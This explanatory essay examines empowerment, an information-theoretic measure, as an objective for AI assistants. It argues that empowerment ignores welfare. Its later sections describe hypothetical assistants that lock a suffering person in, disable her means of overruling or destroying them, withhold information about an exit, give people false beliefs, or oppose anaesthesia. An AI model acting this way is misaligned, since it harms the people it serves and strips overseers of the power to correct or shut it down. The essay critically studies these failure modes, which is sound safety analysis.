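# Why empowerment ignores whether the states a person can control are good to be in

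## What does empowerment measure, and why would an AI assistant maximise it for someone?

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much the actions of an agent (an animal, robot or person) can influence what it later senses. Empowerment is high where the agent's actions can lead to many outcomes that it can tell apart, and zero where nothing it does makes a difference it could notice. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the idea in 2005 as a general-purpose motive for organisms and robots.

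Several groups have since proposed a second use for empowerment, in which a robot or computer program helps a person by choosing the actions that make that person's empowerment as high as possible. Such an assistant would not need to learn what the person wants or values. This is also a worry, because empowerment measures how many outcomes a person can bring about and how reliably, but not whether any of those outcomes is pleasant, painful or dull.

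### The loop of acting and sensing

An agent senses the world, acts on it, and senses the result. Chen and Prokopenko (2025), in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, break each turn of this loop into four steps. The state of the world produces a sensor reading. The agent updates its memory using the reading and what it already remembers. The memory determines the next action, or at least the probabilities of the possible actions. The action and the current state of the world together produce the next state. For example, a person who walks into a dark kitchen sees nothing, remembers where the switch is, presses it, and sees the room light up.

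Empowerment concerns how an agent's actions affect its later sensor readings. Information theory treats this link as a communication channel. The action is the signal, the world is the line that carries the signal and may garble it, and the agent's own sensors are the receiver at a later time. If you can tell a lot from the reading about which action the agent took, the action made a perceptible difference, but it made none if the reading would have been the same, or equally random, whatever the agent did.

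Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, build the number from a few standard quantities. Write A for the action and S for the later sensor reading. The entropy of S is the uncertainty about the reading before anyone sees it:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The sum runs over all possible readings s, and p(s) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely readings have an entropy of 3 bits, and a reading that is certain in advance has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy H(S | A) is the average uncertainty about the reading that remains for someone who knows the action. Subtracting it gives the mutual information:

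I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

This is the average number of bits that knowing either the action or the reading gives about the other.

Mutual information depends on how the world responds to actions, but also on how often the agent takes each one. Someone who presses "on" every single time sends no information through even a perfect switch, because the state of the lamp is never in doubt. To get a number that belongs to the channel alone, information theorists take the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. This is the channel capacity:

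C = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Empowerment applies the same formula to a sequence of n actions and the sensor reading at the end of it. For a world that is in state r at time t, the n-step empowerment is

E(r) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here Aⁿ stands for the n actions from time t onwards, Sₜ₊ₙ for the sensor reading n steps later, and p(aⁿ) for a probability distribution over whole sequences of actions. In the basic version, the agent fixes each sequence in advance and does not adjust it to what it senses. The number n is the horizon, which whoever does the calculation has to choose.

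### Two small cases

A woman sits in a room with three lamps, each with its own switch. At each of three steps, she may flip one switch or do nothing. There are 4³ = 64 possible sequences of actions, but only 2³ = 8 patterns of lit and unlit lamps at the end. The switches never fail, so each sequence leads to exactly one pattern and H(S | A) is zero. The mutual information is therefore H(S), which is largest when all eight patterns are equally likely. She can make them equally likely by picking one sequence for each pattern and choosing among those eight at random. Her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

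Salge and colleagues show that the same shortcut works in any world without chance, where empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can reach. Doubling the number of distinguishable outcomes therefore adds one bit. The 56 spare sequences in the room add nothing, because they only repeat outcomes she can already produce.

Chance changes the calculation. Suppose that the room has a single lamp with a two-way switch, and that 11% of the time the lamp does the opposite of what she chose. Even someone who knows her choice is then unsure of the result:

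H(S | A) = 0.11 × log₂(1/0.11) + 0.89 × log₂(1/0.89) ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 bit

If she chooses "on" and "off" equally often, the lamp is on half the time, H(S) is 1 bit, and the mutual information is about 0.5 bit. If she chooses "on" nine times in ten, H(S) falls to about 0.70 bit and the mutual information to about 0.20. The even mixture gives the most mutual information, so her empowerment is about 0.5 bit. A switch that always worked would give 1 bit, and one that lit the lamp at random would give zero. A failure rate of 11% halves the capacity because no one can tell from the lamp alone which presses failed. In larger noisy worlds the best mixture is harder to find, and researchers use the iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find it.

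### What the maximum is for

In the room with three lamps, the maximising distribution produces each of the eight patterns one time in eight, though nobody uses lamps that way. The woman may light the same reading lamp every evening for years, but her empowerment is still 3 bits because the calculation concerns what she could do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the procedure to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the maximising distribution "a device for scoring the state" and point out that the formula has no variable for the person's goal.

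An agent that seeks empowerment therefore uses one distribution to score states and a different rule to choose its actions. Typically, it scores each state it could enter next and takes the action that leads to the highest-scoring one. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) illustrates the difference with a cliff. An agent may prefer a place from which it could jump, because jumping is one more option, but never jump, because it would break or face a long climb back.

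The early literature was looser on this point. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wrote in *Empowerment*, a 2005 conference paper, that the maximising distribution can be read as the actions an agent should follow to inject the most information into its sensors. That is true of an agent with that unusual aim, but not of one that looks for high-scoring states. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) drops the maximum and uses the person's actual behaviour instead, a variant called effective empowerment.

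### Sensor readings or states of the world

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put the receiving end of the channel inside the agent so that control counts only if the agent can perceive its effects, directly or indirectly. In their example, a neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but a patient who never perceives the result will never know of this control.

A second paper from 2005, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, shows that what an agent senses can change its empowerment even when its actions have the same physical effects. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv simulated an agent on an endless grid, where it could step in four directions or stay put. After five steps it could be on any of 61 squares, so its empowerment was log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. They then added a box that the agent could push. When the agent sensed only its own position, its empowerment stayed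 at 5.93 bits everywhere. When it also sensed the box's position, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because it could now distinguish between routes that ended on the same square but left the box in different places.

Many later papers replace the sensor reading with the state of the world. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, measure the channel from a person's actions to the final state. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses the joint state of person and robot, without separate observations for either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the whole path of states up to the horizon and let the person react to events along the way. Using states is convenient because nobody has to model what a person can see or feel.

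Empowerment also depends on whether the output is the person's sensor reading or the state of the world. If one of the three lamps is behind a closed door, the woman can tell only four patterns apart, so her empowerment is 2 bits when measured by her sensor reading but still 3 bits when measured by the state. The state version is never lower, because a reading can carry information about her actions only through the state. An assistant that uses the state version can therefore raise its score by giving a person influence over things the person will never notice.

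Another difficulty is that someone has to choose the sensors. Salge and Polani note that an agent that senses only its position will care only about mobility, while one with vision may also care about the views it can reach. When a robot's partner is human, the model of that person's senses determines which of their abilities the robot will protect.

### A guide for organisms that lack a specific drive

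The founding papers are about how animals manage to behave sensibly in a world where a single wrong action can kill them, and have little to do with assistants. Klyubin and colleagues argued that evolution corrects behaviour through death, which seems to give a small population far too little feedback to learn from. They conjectured that organisms might use a utility function (a rule that ranks situations from worse to better) that is local, so that an individual can work it out from its own surroundings, and universal, so that it takes the same form in every species. A bacterium does well near sugar, a chimpanzee with high status, and a person with money in the bank, and on their account each of these brings more options. They also drew on the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players learnt to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

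In the 2008 paper, empowerment would guide survival-relevant behaviour "wherever more specific drives have not (yet) been established". Klyubin and colleagues suggest that over evolutionary time it might condense into particular drives, such as hunger, pain avoidance and temperature regulation. On this view, an animal in pain already has a drive to move away from the cause, and empowerment covers situations where no such drive exists. The title *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* contains the same restriction, and the paper sums up its advice as keeping one's options open, "everything else being equal", a condition that an assistant maximising only empowerment ignores.

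The founders of empowerment did not assume that a high score marks a good state. One of their simulations has a pole hinged to a moving cart. An agent that moved towards higher empowerment kept the pole upright, although nobody had given it that task. Klyubin and colleagues remark that it is "not obvious" why states with high empowerment should match the states people consider good, and note that somebody might want the pole to fall to the right. They reply that it is easy to let an upright pole drop to the right but hard to raise a fallen one, so a state with high empowerment is a sensible place to wait while the goal is still unknown. Salge and colleagues make a similar case with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. They describe empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for an organism's future fitness.

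### From the robot to the person beside it

Salge and Polani applied empowerment to a robot's human partner, taking as their model the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. The laws forbid a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm, require it to obey human orders, and require it to protect itself, with earlier laws taking priority. A robot that followed them would have to understand words such as "harm", whose meaning people themselves dispute in court. Salge and Polani proposed replacing the laws with three channel capacities.

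| Asimov's law | Proposed substitute | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| First: no harm to humans | Human empowerment | From the person's actions to the person's sensors |
| Second: obedience | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | From the person's actions to the robot's sensors |
| Third: self-protection | Robot empowerment | From the robot's actions to the robot's sensors |

A robot that maximises human empowerment chooses its own actions to raise the person's empowerment. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but cannot damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so the robot goes there and the person can pass. The person's empowerment is low when the robot is right beside them, because its body is an obstacle. Salge and Polani also describe a dungeon game in which a computer-controlled companion, using a mixture of such measures, avoided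 blocking the player and killed enemies that were about to shoot. The companion had no rule about protecting anyone. But a dead player has zero empowerment because they can't influence anything, so a companion that keeps the player's empowerment high will also keep the player alive.

Despite what their title might suggest, Salge and Polani say outright that their empowerment measures do not give a complete account of ethical behaviour for robots. They treat the measures as secondary to the robot's job. The robot would also need to recognise people and have a workable model of what they can do and perceive.

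### Help without guessing what someone wants

In most work on machine assistance, the machine instead watches what a person does, infers a goal, and helps with that goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists reasons why this is hard: people act against their own stated goals, may not know what their goals are, and change their minds. A machine that infers a slightly wrong goal can do harm by pursuing it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also want to avoid relying on a person's actual current goals, but they object that the channel capacity has no clear interpretation as the ability to attain goals.

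Du and colleagues compared inferring a person's goal with maximising their empowerment in a grid simulation. Four heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and an assistant could move the blocks but did not know which square the person wanted to reach. When the goal-inferring assistant considered two candidate squares and one was right, it succeeded in all 100 trials, and the person needed 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 55% when neither candidate was right, and to 50% when the assistant considered every square. In the failures, the assistant pushed a block onto the square the person wanted, and the person then stood still beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, in 4.8 steps on average.

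This is good evidence that an assistant can help without knowing the goal, though somewhat more slowly. We can learn little from it about human good, because the simulated person wanted only to reach a square, and no square was unpleasant to stand on. Du and colleagues then tested real users, who had to land a simulated spacecraft, a task most players find very difficult. In place of empowerment, the assistant used a measure that is easier to compute, the spread of the final states that random actions would produce. It learnt to steady the craft, and the users landed successfully more often.

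Another reason to maximise empowerment is that it favours help that leaves decisions to the person. Suppose heavy objects block someone's way down a hallway. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could move the objects and let the person walk. Raising empowerment favours moving the objects, which leaves the person to choose where to go. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help with writing code. The assistant fills in text that is predictable from what the programmer has already written and stops where the continuation becomes uncertain, so that the programmer still makes the design decisions.

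### What it means for a situation to be good to be in

Whether any of this serves a person well depends on what is good for that person. Welfare is the usual word for how well someone's life or situation goes for them, and philosophers' accounts of it fall into three broad families.

Hedonists hold that welfare depends on how life feels, so pleasure makes a situation better for someone and pain makes it worse. Desire theorists hold that it depends on whether people get what they want. On their view, a climber who is cold and exhausted but exactly where she has always wanted to be may be doing well, even if she feels more pain than pleasure. Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would keep if properly informed. A third group thinks that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge, health and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On this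 view, someone who lives happily among false friends is doing badly because she lacks real friendship, though a hedonist would say she is doing well.

Such lists often include freedom to choose, which would make some control over one's life good in itself. The economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, on which Heitzig and Potham draw, goes further, judging how people fare largely by what they are able to do and be. Even so, a person can have many options and lack much else on the list.

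A situation can also be good to start from without being good to be in. A railway junction with trains leaving in every direction gives a traveller many places to go, but waiting there on a freezing night is miserable. The three families would explain the misery differently, but they seldom conflict in clear cases. All of them imply that someone is badly off if they are in constant pain, want it to stop, and are too ill to see friends or work.

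## Why does the formula take no account of how good the states are?

A person in constant pain is badly off on all three accounts of welfare. Her empowerment can still be high, because pain lowers empowerment only by interfering with what she can do or perceive.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), a paper about simulated agents that rearrange a world of blocks, introduces empowerment through the question "what would be a good state to be in?" Its answer is a state from which the agent has a lot of influence. A measure meant to work for every organism and robot can't include a list of outcomes worth having, because the list would differ from one to the next. To be that general, empowerment has to ignore how good the states are, and a few lines of proof from the formula show that it does.

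### Exchanging pleasant outcomes for painful ones

Written out in full, the mutual information between actions and later sensor readings is

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)]

The sum runs over every pair of an action a and a reading s, and every quantity in it is a probability. The letter s only identifies which reading a probability belongs to and does not describe that reading.

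Suppose the pleasant outcomes become painful and the painful ones pleasant, while each action still leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. This is a relabelling in which each reading s gets a new name f(s) and no two readings share a name. The probability of f(s) after an action is then the old probability of s after that action. The sum has the same terms as before, perhaps in a different order, so its total is the same. Since this is true for every choice of p(a), the largest total that any choice can achieve, the channel capacity, is also the same.

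If the woman with three lamps has four steps instead of three, she can still produce only eight patterns of light, so her empowerment is 3 bits. Suppose all eight are pleasant. A second room has four switches, each of which chooses between two unpleasant things: a whistle or a drone, a glare or a flicker, a smell of bleach or of rot, a cold draught or stifling heat. Whatever she does, she suffers four of them at once, but she can produce 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so her empowerment is 4 bits. If the sixteen combinations were delightful and the eight patterns of light were agony, her empowerment would still be 4 bits in the second room and 3 bits in the first.

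A reward function, the usual way to give a machine an aim, assigns a number to each outcome. If a pleasant outcome is worth +1 and a painful one −1, the first room is worth +1 and the second −1, and swapping the rooms' qualities swaps their values. Empowerment assigns no such number to outcomes, and none can be recovered from the empowerment score, because the pleasant and painful versions of a room have the same score. Any rule based on empowerment alone, such as a threshold or a rescaling, must therefore treat the two versions alike. Salge and colleagues, in their introduction to the field, warn of a related limit: an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal that someone else has chosen for it unless the goal happens to be a highly empowered state.

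The proof also applies to properties other than pleasure and pain. When Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for the pole on a cart, they divided the pole's angle into 101 equal bins and used the bin as the sensor reading. If they had numbered the bins at random, every score would have been the same and the agent would have balanced the pole just as it did, because the formula does not use how close the angles are to each other.

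The standard formula takes the maximum over all possible ways of acting, so a person's actual habits and dislikes don't affect the result. A woman who finds a pattern of light painful will avoid it, so exchanging the qualities would change her behaviour but not her empowerment.

Effective empowerment does use her actual behaviour, so the exchange can change its value, but the value need not rise when she is better off. If one of the eight patterns is comfortable and she chooses it every time, the mutual information between her actions and the outcomes is zero. If all eight hurt and she keeps trying them at random in the hope of relief, it is 3 bits.

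### Shuffled keys

Designers of interfaces for people with disabilities have encountered the same property. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) wanted to train an interface that turns a person's raw signals, such as eye movements or hand gestures, into the actions of a computer or robot. The interface would not be told the person's goal. One candidate objective was the information that flows from the person's commands to the next state of the world.

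That aim does not distinguish an ordinary keyboard from a scrambled one. If someone reassigns the keys at random, each key still produces exactly one character. A keyboard with 32 keys can transmit 5 bits per press both before and after the shuffle, although a typist who presses "a" may now get "q". The shuffle changes which action leads to which outcome, whereas the exchange of pleasant and painful rooms changed how good each outcome was. Neither affects how many outcomes the person can produce or how reliably.

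Reddy and colleagues therefore added a second quantity, the information that the current state gives about the person's command. They assumed that people issue more erratic commands when an interface confuses them, so that a confusing interface would score lower. With X for the command, S for the current state and S′ for the next state, the two quantities combine into one:

I(S; X) + I(X; S′ | S) = I(X; (S, S′))

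The bar in the second term means "for someone who already knows S". The equation is a case of the chain rule, where the information in a pair of things is the information in the first plus what the second adds once the first is known.

The added quantity did pick out usable interfaces when twelve people tried the method with a computer mouse. They had to move a cursor to a target, but the interface rotated their movements by an angle that was random at first. The system then adjusted the angle to raise the combined score. People did considerably better with the angles it found than with random ones. Across people and angles, higher scores went with keeping closer to the target (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

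However, the angle tended to settle at either zero or 180 degrees. At 180 degrees, the cursor moves in the opposite direction to the hand. People can learn to compensate for this fairly easily, and their commands are then as steady as with a normal mouse. The repair works only where a bad interface makes people's commands erratic. A painful situation may not do that, because someone can press the right key every time while her hand hurts.

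Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (2026) treat the shuffled keys as a one-step case of a wider result they prove about empowerment and goal attainment. The result concerns the information that a whole course of events gives about which goal a person was pursuing. In their example, there are two possible goals, and an interface delivers the one the person pursues 90% of the time. The rest of the time it fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An observer learns 0.9 bit about the goal on average. If an engineer swaps the wires so that pursuing each goal delivers the other, the observer still learns 0.9 bit, but the person never gets what she was after.

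### What no action can change

The chain rule also shows what happens to a pain that the person can do nothing about. Let the sensor reading have two parts, her place X, which is one of eight spots in her flat that she can reach, and her level of pain K. Then

I(A; (X, K)) = I(A; X) + I(A; K | X)

The last term is how much someone who already knows where she ended up would learn about her actions from the level of pain. If the pain is 7 out of 10 in every future she can reach, they would learn nothing, because its level was certain in advance. The total is then 3 + 0 = 3 bits. Counting gives the same answer, because there are still eight possible readings ("place 1, pain 7", "place 2, pain 7" and so on).

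The score would also be 3 bits if she had no pain at all. Joy that is present in every future she can reach does not change the score either. A ninth spot in the flat would raise it to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so nine places with severe pain in all of them score higher than eight places with none.

The pain is "constant" in the sense that nothing the woman does within the horizon changes it, though someone else may well be able to end it. Suppose a doctor could cure her this afternoon. She can reach eight places before the cure, all with pain, and eight after it, all without pain, so both states score 3 bits. An assistant calculates the two scores separately, and each depends only on differences among the futures she could bring about from that state, so neither score reflects the difference between being ill and being well.

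A pain that comes and goes by itself adds nothing either. Suppose it takes one of four equally likely levels at random, whatever she does. The uncertainty about her reading rises from 3 bits to 5, because there are now 32 equally likely combinations of place and pain. But someone who knows her actions still has 2 bits of uncertainty about the pain, so the mutual information is 5 − 2 = 3 bits, as before.

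In their 2014 paper, Salge and colleagues note that anyone calculating empowerment can safely ignore aspects of the world that the agent cannot influence. Leaving them out makes the calculation faster without changing the result. But it can also omit much that matters to a person's welfare, especially things that are firmly settled, such as an incurable illness, a grief that nothing she does this year will lift, or a friendship that nothing she does will end.

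In the simulation with a box on a grid, an agent had higher empowerment near a box it could push and sense. Salge and colleagues report in their introduction that when the agent could not move the box, each square had the same empowerment whether or not the agent could perceive the box. In both cases, empowerment was lower close to the box because the box was in the way. A thing the agent cannot alter can thus lower its empowerment by blocking its routes, but perceiving that thing makes no difference. Similarly, pain the agent cannot alter can lower its empowerment by limiting what it can do, but feeling the pain makes no difference.

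### A dial for pain

So far the woman has had no control over her pain. Suppose she now gets a dial that sets her pain to any of four levels, and she can use it wherever she goes. If the horizon leaves her time to both move and set the dial, she can reach 8 × 4 = 32 combinations of place and pain, all of which she can tell apart. Her empowerment is log₂ 32 = 5 bits. By the chain rule, 3 bits come from her place and 2 from her pain.

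The calculation does not use the labels on the dial. Her empowerment is 5 bits whether they are 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a ten-point scale or 7, 8, 9 and 10.

The score can fairly be defended for the milder dial, because an option that nobody takes need do no harm. The agent that likes to stand where it could jump off a cliff is safe as long as it never jumps. Similarly, the woman can turn the dial to 0 and leave it there. The 2 extra bits may exaggerate what the dial is worth to her, but having it makes her no worse off. This defence fails for the other dial, because its lowest setting is already severe pain. She has no harmless setting to choose, yet she scores 2 bits more than a woman who can reach the same eight places and is never in pain.

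How much a sensation adds to empowerment depends on how many levels of it a person can produce and tell apart. A heated blanket with two pleasant settings would add 1 bit to the 3 she gets from moving about. The pain dial adds 2 bits, twice as much as the blanket.

Control over pain adds nothing, however, if the pain only repeats information already in the reading. Suppose the dial is gone and each of the eight places hurts to its own fixed degree, the hard chair more than the bed. She can choose how much pain to be in by choosing where to go. But her location completely determines how much it hurts, so the last term of the chain rule is zero and her score is 3 bits, whether or not some of the places are free of pain.

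Salge and colleagues write that an animal burned by fire feels pain through its sensors and moves away, without working out the danger to its health. Pain gives the animal both a signal and a motive to have less of that signal. A calculation of empowerment can include the signal as one more reading to distinguish from the others, but it has nothing that corresponds to the motive.

### When pain does lower the score

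Pain is often an impairment as well as a signal, and as an impairment it does affect empowerment. Three cases with the same eight places show how:

| What the pain does | Effect on the channel | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Stops her reaching six of the eight places | Two outcomes remain | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Makes her movements unreliable, so that half the time she ends up one place further round a ring than she intended | 1 bit of uncertainty remains for someone who knows her actions | 3 − 1 = 2 bits |
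| Clouds her perception, so that she cannot tell neighbouring places apart and the eight merge into four pairs | Four distinguishable readings remain | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* describes a robot that would protect people from injury because an injured person can do less, and would avoid interfering with them because interference makes the results of their actions less predictable. Uncertainty from either noise in the world or gaps in the robot's model lowers an option's value in the calculation.

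Severe pain often stops people moving, concentrating or noticing things, and an assistant that relieved it would then raise their score. This route is valuable in practice, but the bits lost measure the disability rather than the pain. If the woman lost the use of the same six places through a painless paralysis, her score would also fall from 3 bits to 1. And if her pain were severe but left her abilities intact, a drug that ended it but made her drowsy enough to confuse neighbouring places would lower her score from 3 bits to 2.

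The dungeon game in the same paper contains a mild example. When enemies threatened both the player and the companion, the companion, whose own empowerment also counted, first saved itself from death while the player took minor damage, then dealt with the enemies. Salge and Polani argue that this may be in the player's interest, since a living companion could be worth the loss of a life point. That is reasonable in a game, where losing a life point does not hurt, but a real wound can be painful without reducing a person's abilities, and empowerment would not register that pain.

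Some impairments also have no effect on the result if the assistant measures the channel to the state of the world. Clouded perception then doesn't lower the woman's empowerment, because her eight places remain distinct in the world even if she can't tell them apart, but losing places or moving unreliably still does.

A similar problem arises when an agent doesn't know where it is starting from. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on an endless grid that can step in four directions. If it knows which square it is on, each step leads to a different, predictable square, and its empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it is, it can learn nothing from its final position about which step it took, so by its own calculation its empowerment is zero. An outside observer who knows the square would still calculate 2 bits. In the same way, an assistant with an accurate map could overestimate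 how much control a delirious patient has.

### What the choice of sensors decides

An assistant that uses a person's sensor readings needs a model of those readings, and someone has to decide whether the model includes pain. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* points out that this decision affects what the robot will protect.

A designer worried about pain might therefore want to include it in what the sensors record. For the woman with eight places and a dial that sets her pain from 7 to 10, empowerment is 3 bits if the sensors record only her place, 5 if they record both place and pain, and 2 if they record only pain. With pain-only sensors, a woman who never feels pain, whatever she does, scores zero because her reading never changes, so she ranks below someone whose pain never drops under 7.

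Finer sensors make the effect larger. If the dial had sixteen settings between 7 and 10 and the woman could feel the difference between them, a model that recorded every level would give 4 bits for the dial instead of 2. A designer can therefore make control over pain count for as much as they like, but this doesn't make less pain score higher than more pain. Sensors that recorded comfort finely and lumped all pain together would favour comfort, but only because the designer had already judged which outcomes were comfortable.

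## Could an assistant keep a person in a painful or dreary situation because they have more control there?

Empowerment takes no account of pain, which can harm a person only when something acts on the score. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment steers them towards states that score high. If a painful state scores higher than a comfortable one, the assistant has a reason to keep the person in the painful one.

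### The closed exit

Suppose a woman is in a room where she is always in pain. At each step she can bring about any one of 16 outcomes that she can tell apart. Fifteen leave her in the room, in one kind of pain or another, with the same choices at the next step. The sixteenth takes her to a comfortable place, where she stays from then on and has only two outcomes to choose between. Her one-step empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits in the room and log₂ 2 = 1 bit in the comfortable place.

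If her assistant locks the door, she has 15 outcomes instead of 16, and the room's score falls by about 0.09 bit, from 4 bits to about 3.91 (log₂ 15). If the assistant instead left the door open and removed the most painful of the other outcomes, the score would fall by the same amount, because she would again have 15.

An assistant that adds up the woman's empowerment over time will lock the door, because she would otherwise leave as soon as she could for a place where she has less empowerment. Over ten steps, an open door gives one step at 4 bits and nine at 1 bit, for a total of 13 bits. A locked door gives ten steps at 3.91 bits, for a total of about 39. An assistant that looked only at her present empowerment would leave the door open, since 4 bits is more than 3.91.

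The comparison comes out the same way if she is slower to leave:

| Door | What she does | Total over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Leaves at the first step | 13 bits |
| Open | Leaves at the fifth step | 25 bits |
| Open | Picks one of the 16 outcomes at random each time | about 33 bits on average |
| Open | Never leaves | 40 bits |
| Locked | Cannot leave | about 39 bits |

The open door scores higher only if she hardly ever uses it. If her chance of leaving were the same at every step, it would have to be below about 0.7%.

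The assistant's choice depends on how many outcomes the place outside offers, not on how comfortable it is. If she would leave at once, the assistant locks the door if the place outside has 14 outcomes or fewer and leaves it open if there are 15 or more. If there were 32, the assistant would have a reason to hurry her out, even if the room were comfortable and the place outside painful.

### What the assistant must be like

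The result holds only if the assistant scores the states that the person will actually occupy, and not just the choices open to her now. This is a common design. Du and colleagues trained their assistants to maximise a sum of rewards over time, with the person's empowerment at each step as part of the reward. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, used the same kind of sum for the number of states that another agent can reach. Both sums discount the future, so each step counts for somewhat less than the one before. In the example, the assistant would keep the door open only if the discount were extreme, with each step counting for about 3% as much as the one before.

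The assistant must also be able to affect whether the person leaves. It could lock the door or, if the person relies on it for information, fail to mention that there is one. Heitzig and Potham consider a subtler method. The robot they designed maximises a measure of goal-attainment power (how likely people would be to reach each of many possible goals) instead of channel capacity. They think that when true beliefs about how others will behave would leave everyone able to attain less, the robot might give people false ones.

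The assistant would also lock the woman in only if the rest of its objective gave comfort no weight, or too little to change its choice. Suppose a designer adds a bonus for every step she spends in comfort. The bonus would have to be worth about 2.9 bits a step before the assistant would leave the door open, and at 2 bits it would still lock her in. The designer would also need some way to recognise comfort, and part of the appeal of empowerment was that nobody would need one.

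### Why can't she simply leave?

One objection is that a person with high empowerment wouldn't stay very miserable for long, because they would use their control to leave the bad situation.

This is a good argument about people who have no such assistant. With the door open, the woman has both a reason to leave and the ability to do so, so she leaves at the first step and spends the other nine in comfort. But 3.91 bits also looks like a lot of control, and there it means that she can bring about 15 different outcomes, none of which is leaving. We can't learn from the number of outcomes whether a particular one is among them. A prisoner with the run of a large prison, with its library, workshops and exercise yard, may well have more distinguishable outcomes within reach than a free man in a bare rented room.

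A defender could reply that someone with real control could overrule the assistant by breaking the lock or switching the machine off. If she can, the assistant has no power over the exit and the example fails. But the assistant has as much reason to remove her ability to overrule it as it had to lock the door, because she could use that ability to leave. Leaving the ability in place adds about 0.09 bit to the room's score, but if she uses it at once, the ten-step total drops by about 26 bits.

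Heitzig and Potham derive something similar for their own robot. In their model, a person has one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it, and the robot can disable either. The person can do more with the robot's help than without it. Under most settings of the model, the robot disables the destroy button, because the person would lose its help permanently. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it predicts that people will press the button too often or they depend on the robot too heavily.

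Nothing stops an assistant that maximises only empowerment from keeping a person in a painful place when that place offers more options than a comfortable one. Such cases may be unusual, and a better form of the objection is that the numbers are contrived because painful places often offer fewer options. When they do, the assistant helps people to leave.

### The dreary case

Boredom is an even better example than pain. An assistant rewarded for empowering a person has a reason to relieve pain that disables them, but less reason to relieve boredom, because boredom leaves most of their abilities intact.

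Suppose a man can spend his evening in one of two places. In a records office, he can take any of 1,024 forms off the shelves and read it. The forms are almost identical, but he can tell them apart by their serial numbers. At a concert, he can stay in his seat or walk out. Looking one choice ahead, his empowerment is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits in the records office and 1 bit at the concert. An assistant that arranged his evenings to maximise this empowerment would always send him to the records office, however much he loved music.

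The records office would score close to zero if all the forms counted as the same outcome. But, as with the choice of sensors, the designer would have to decide that the differences between the forms don't matter.

An assistant could also produce dreariness by adding options. Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot maximising channel capacity would offer people as many choices as possible. Their own robot stops sooner, because people faced with a long menu make mistakes. They show that it would offer roughly

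k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

options, where β measures how reliably the person picks what they are after, and ζ how strongly the robot prefers a few dependable options to many doubtful ones. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the menu has about 19 items, and the person picks the intended one slightly more than half the time. This protects people from confusion, but it does not protect them from tedium. As β rises, the menu grows without limit, so someone who never made a mistake could face an endless list of dull choices.

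Cannell (2022) argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that much of what people call fun is a form of empowerment, and that video games are popular because they give players an exaggerated sense of it. If he is right, a place with plenty of control should usually be enjoyable. A reader of the essay replied that people want to have fun and not to suffer as ends in themselves, whatever evolutionary purpose those wants once served. The records office example supports the reader, because a person can have a great deal of control over things that bore him, even if control is one source of fun.

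### Good things that require giving up control

The woman behind the door wanted to leave a bad place. An assistant that maximises empowerment would also have reason to stop people entering good places if being there means giving up control for a while.

A sleeping person, for example, can bring about almost nothing, so their empowerment is close to zero. An assistant that looked a few days ahead would still let people sleep, because exhaustion makes them clumsy and confused, which lowers their empowerment later. But it would have no reason to let them sleep longer than they need to avoid exhaustion, so it would count a lazy Sunday morning in bed purely as a loss.

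Suppose that a patient's pain does not limit what she can do, so she has 3 bits of empowerment at every step. An operation under general anaesthesia would end the pain but leave her unconscious, with 0 bits, for two steps. Over ten steps, she gets 8 × 3 = 24 bits with the operation and 30 without it, so the assistant opposes it. If the pain had disabled her and cut her empowerment to 1 bit per step, she would get 24 bits with the operation and 10 without it, so the assistant would support it.

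Even then, the assistant would prefer surgery without the anaesthetic, provided that it went equally well. If the patient were awake and could nod or shake her head, those two steps would be worth 1 bit each instead of zero, and the total would rise from 24 bits to 26.

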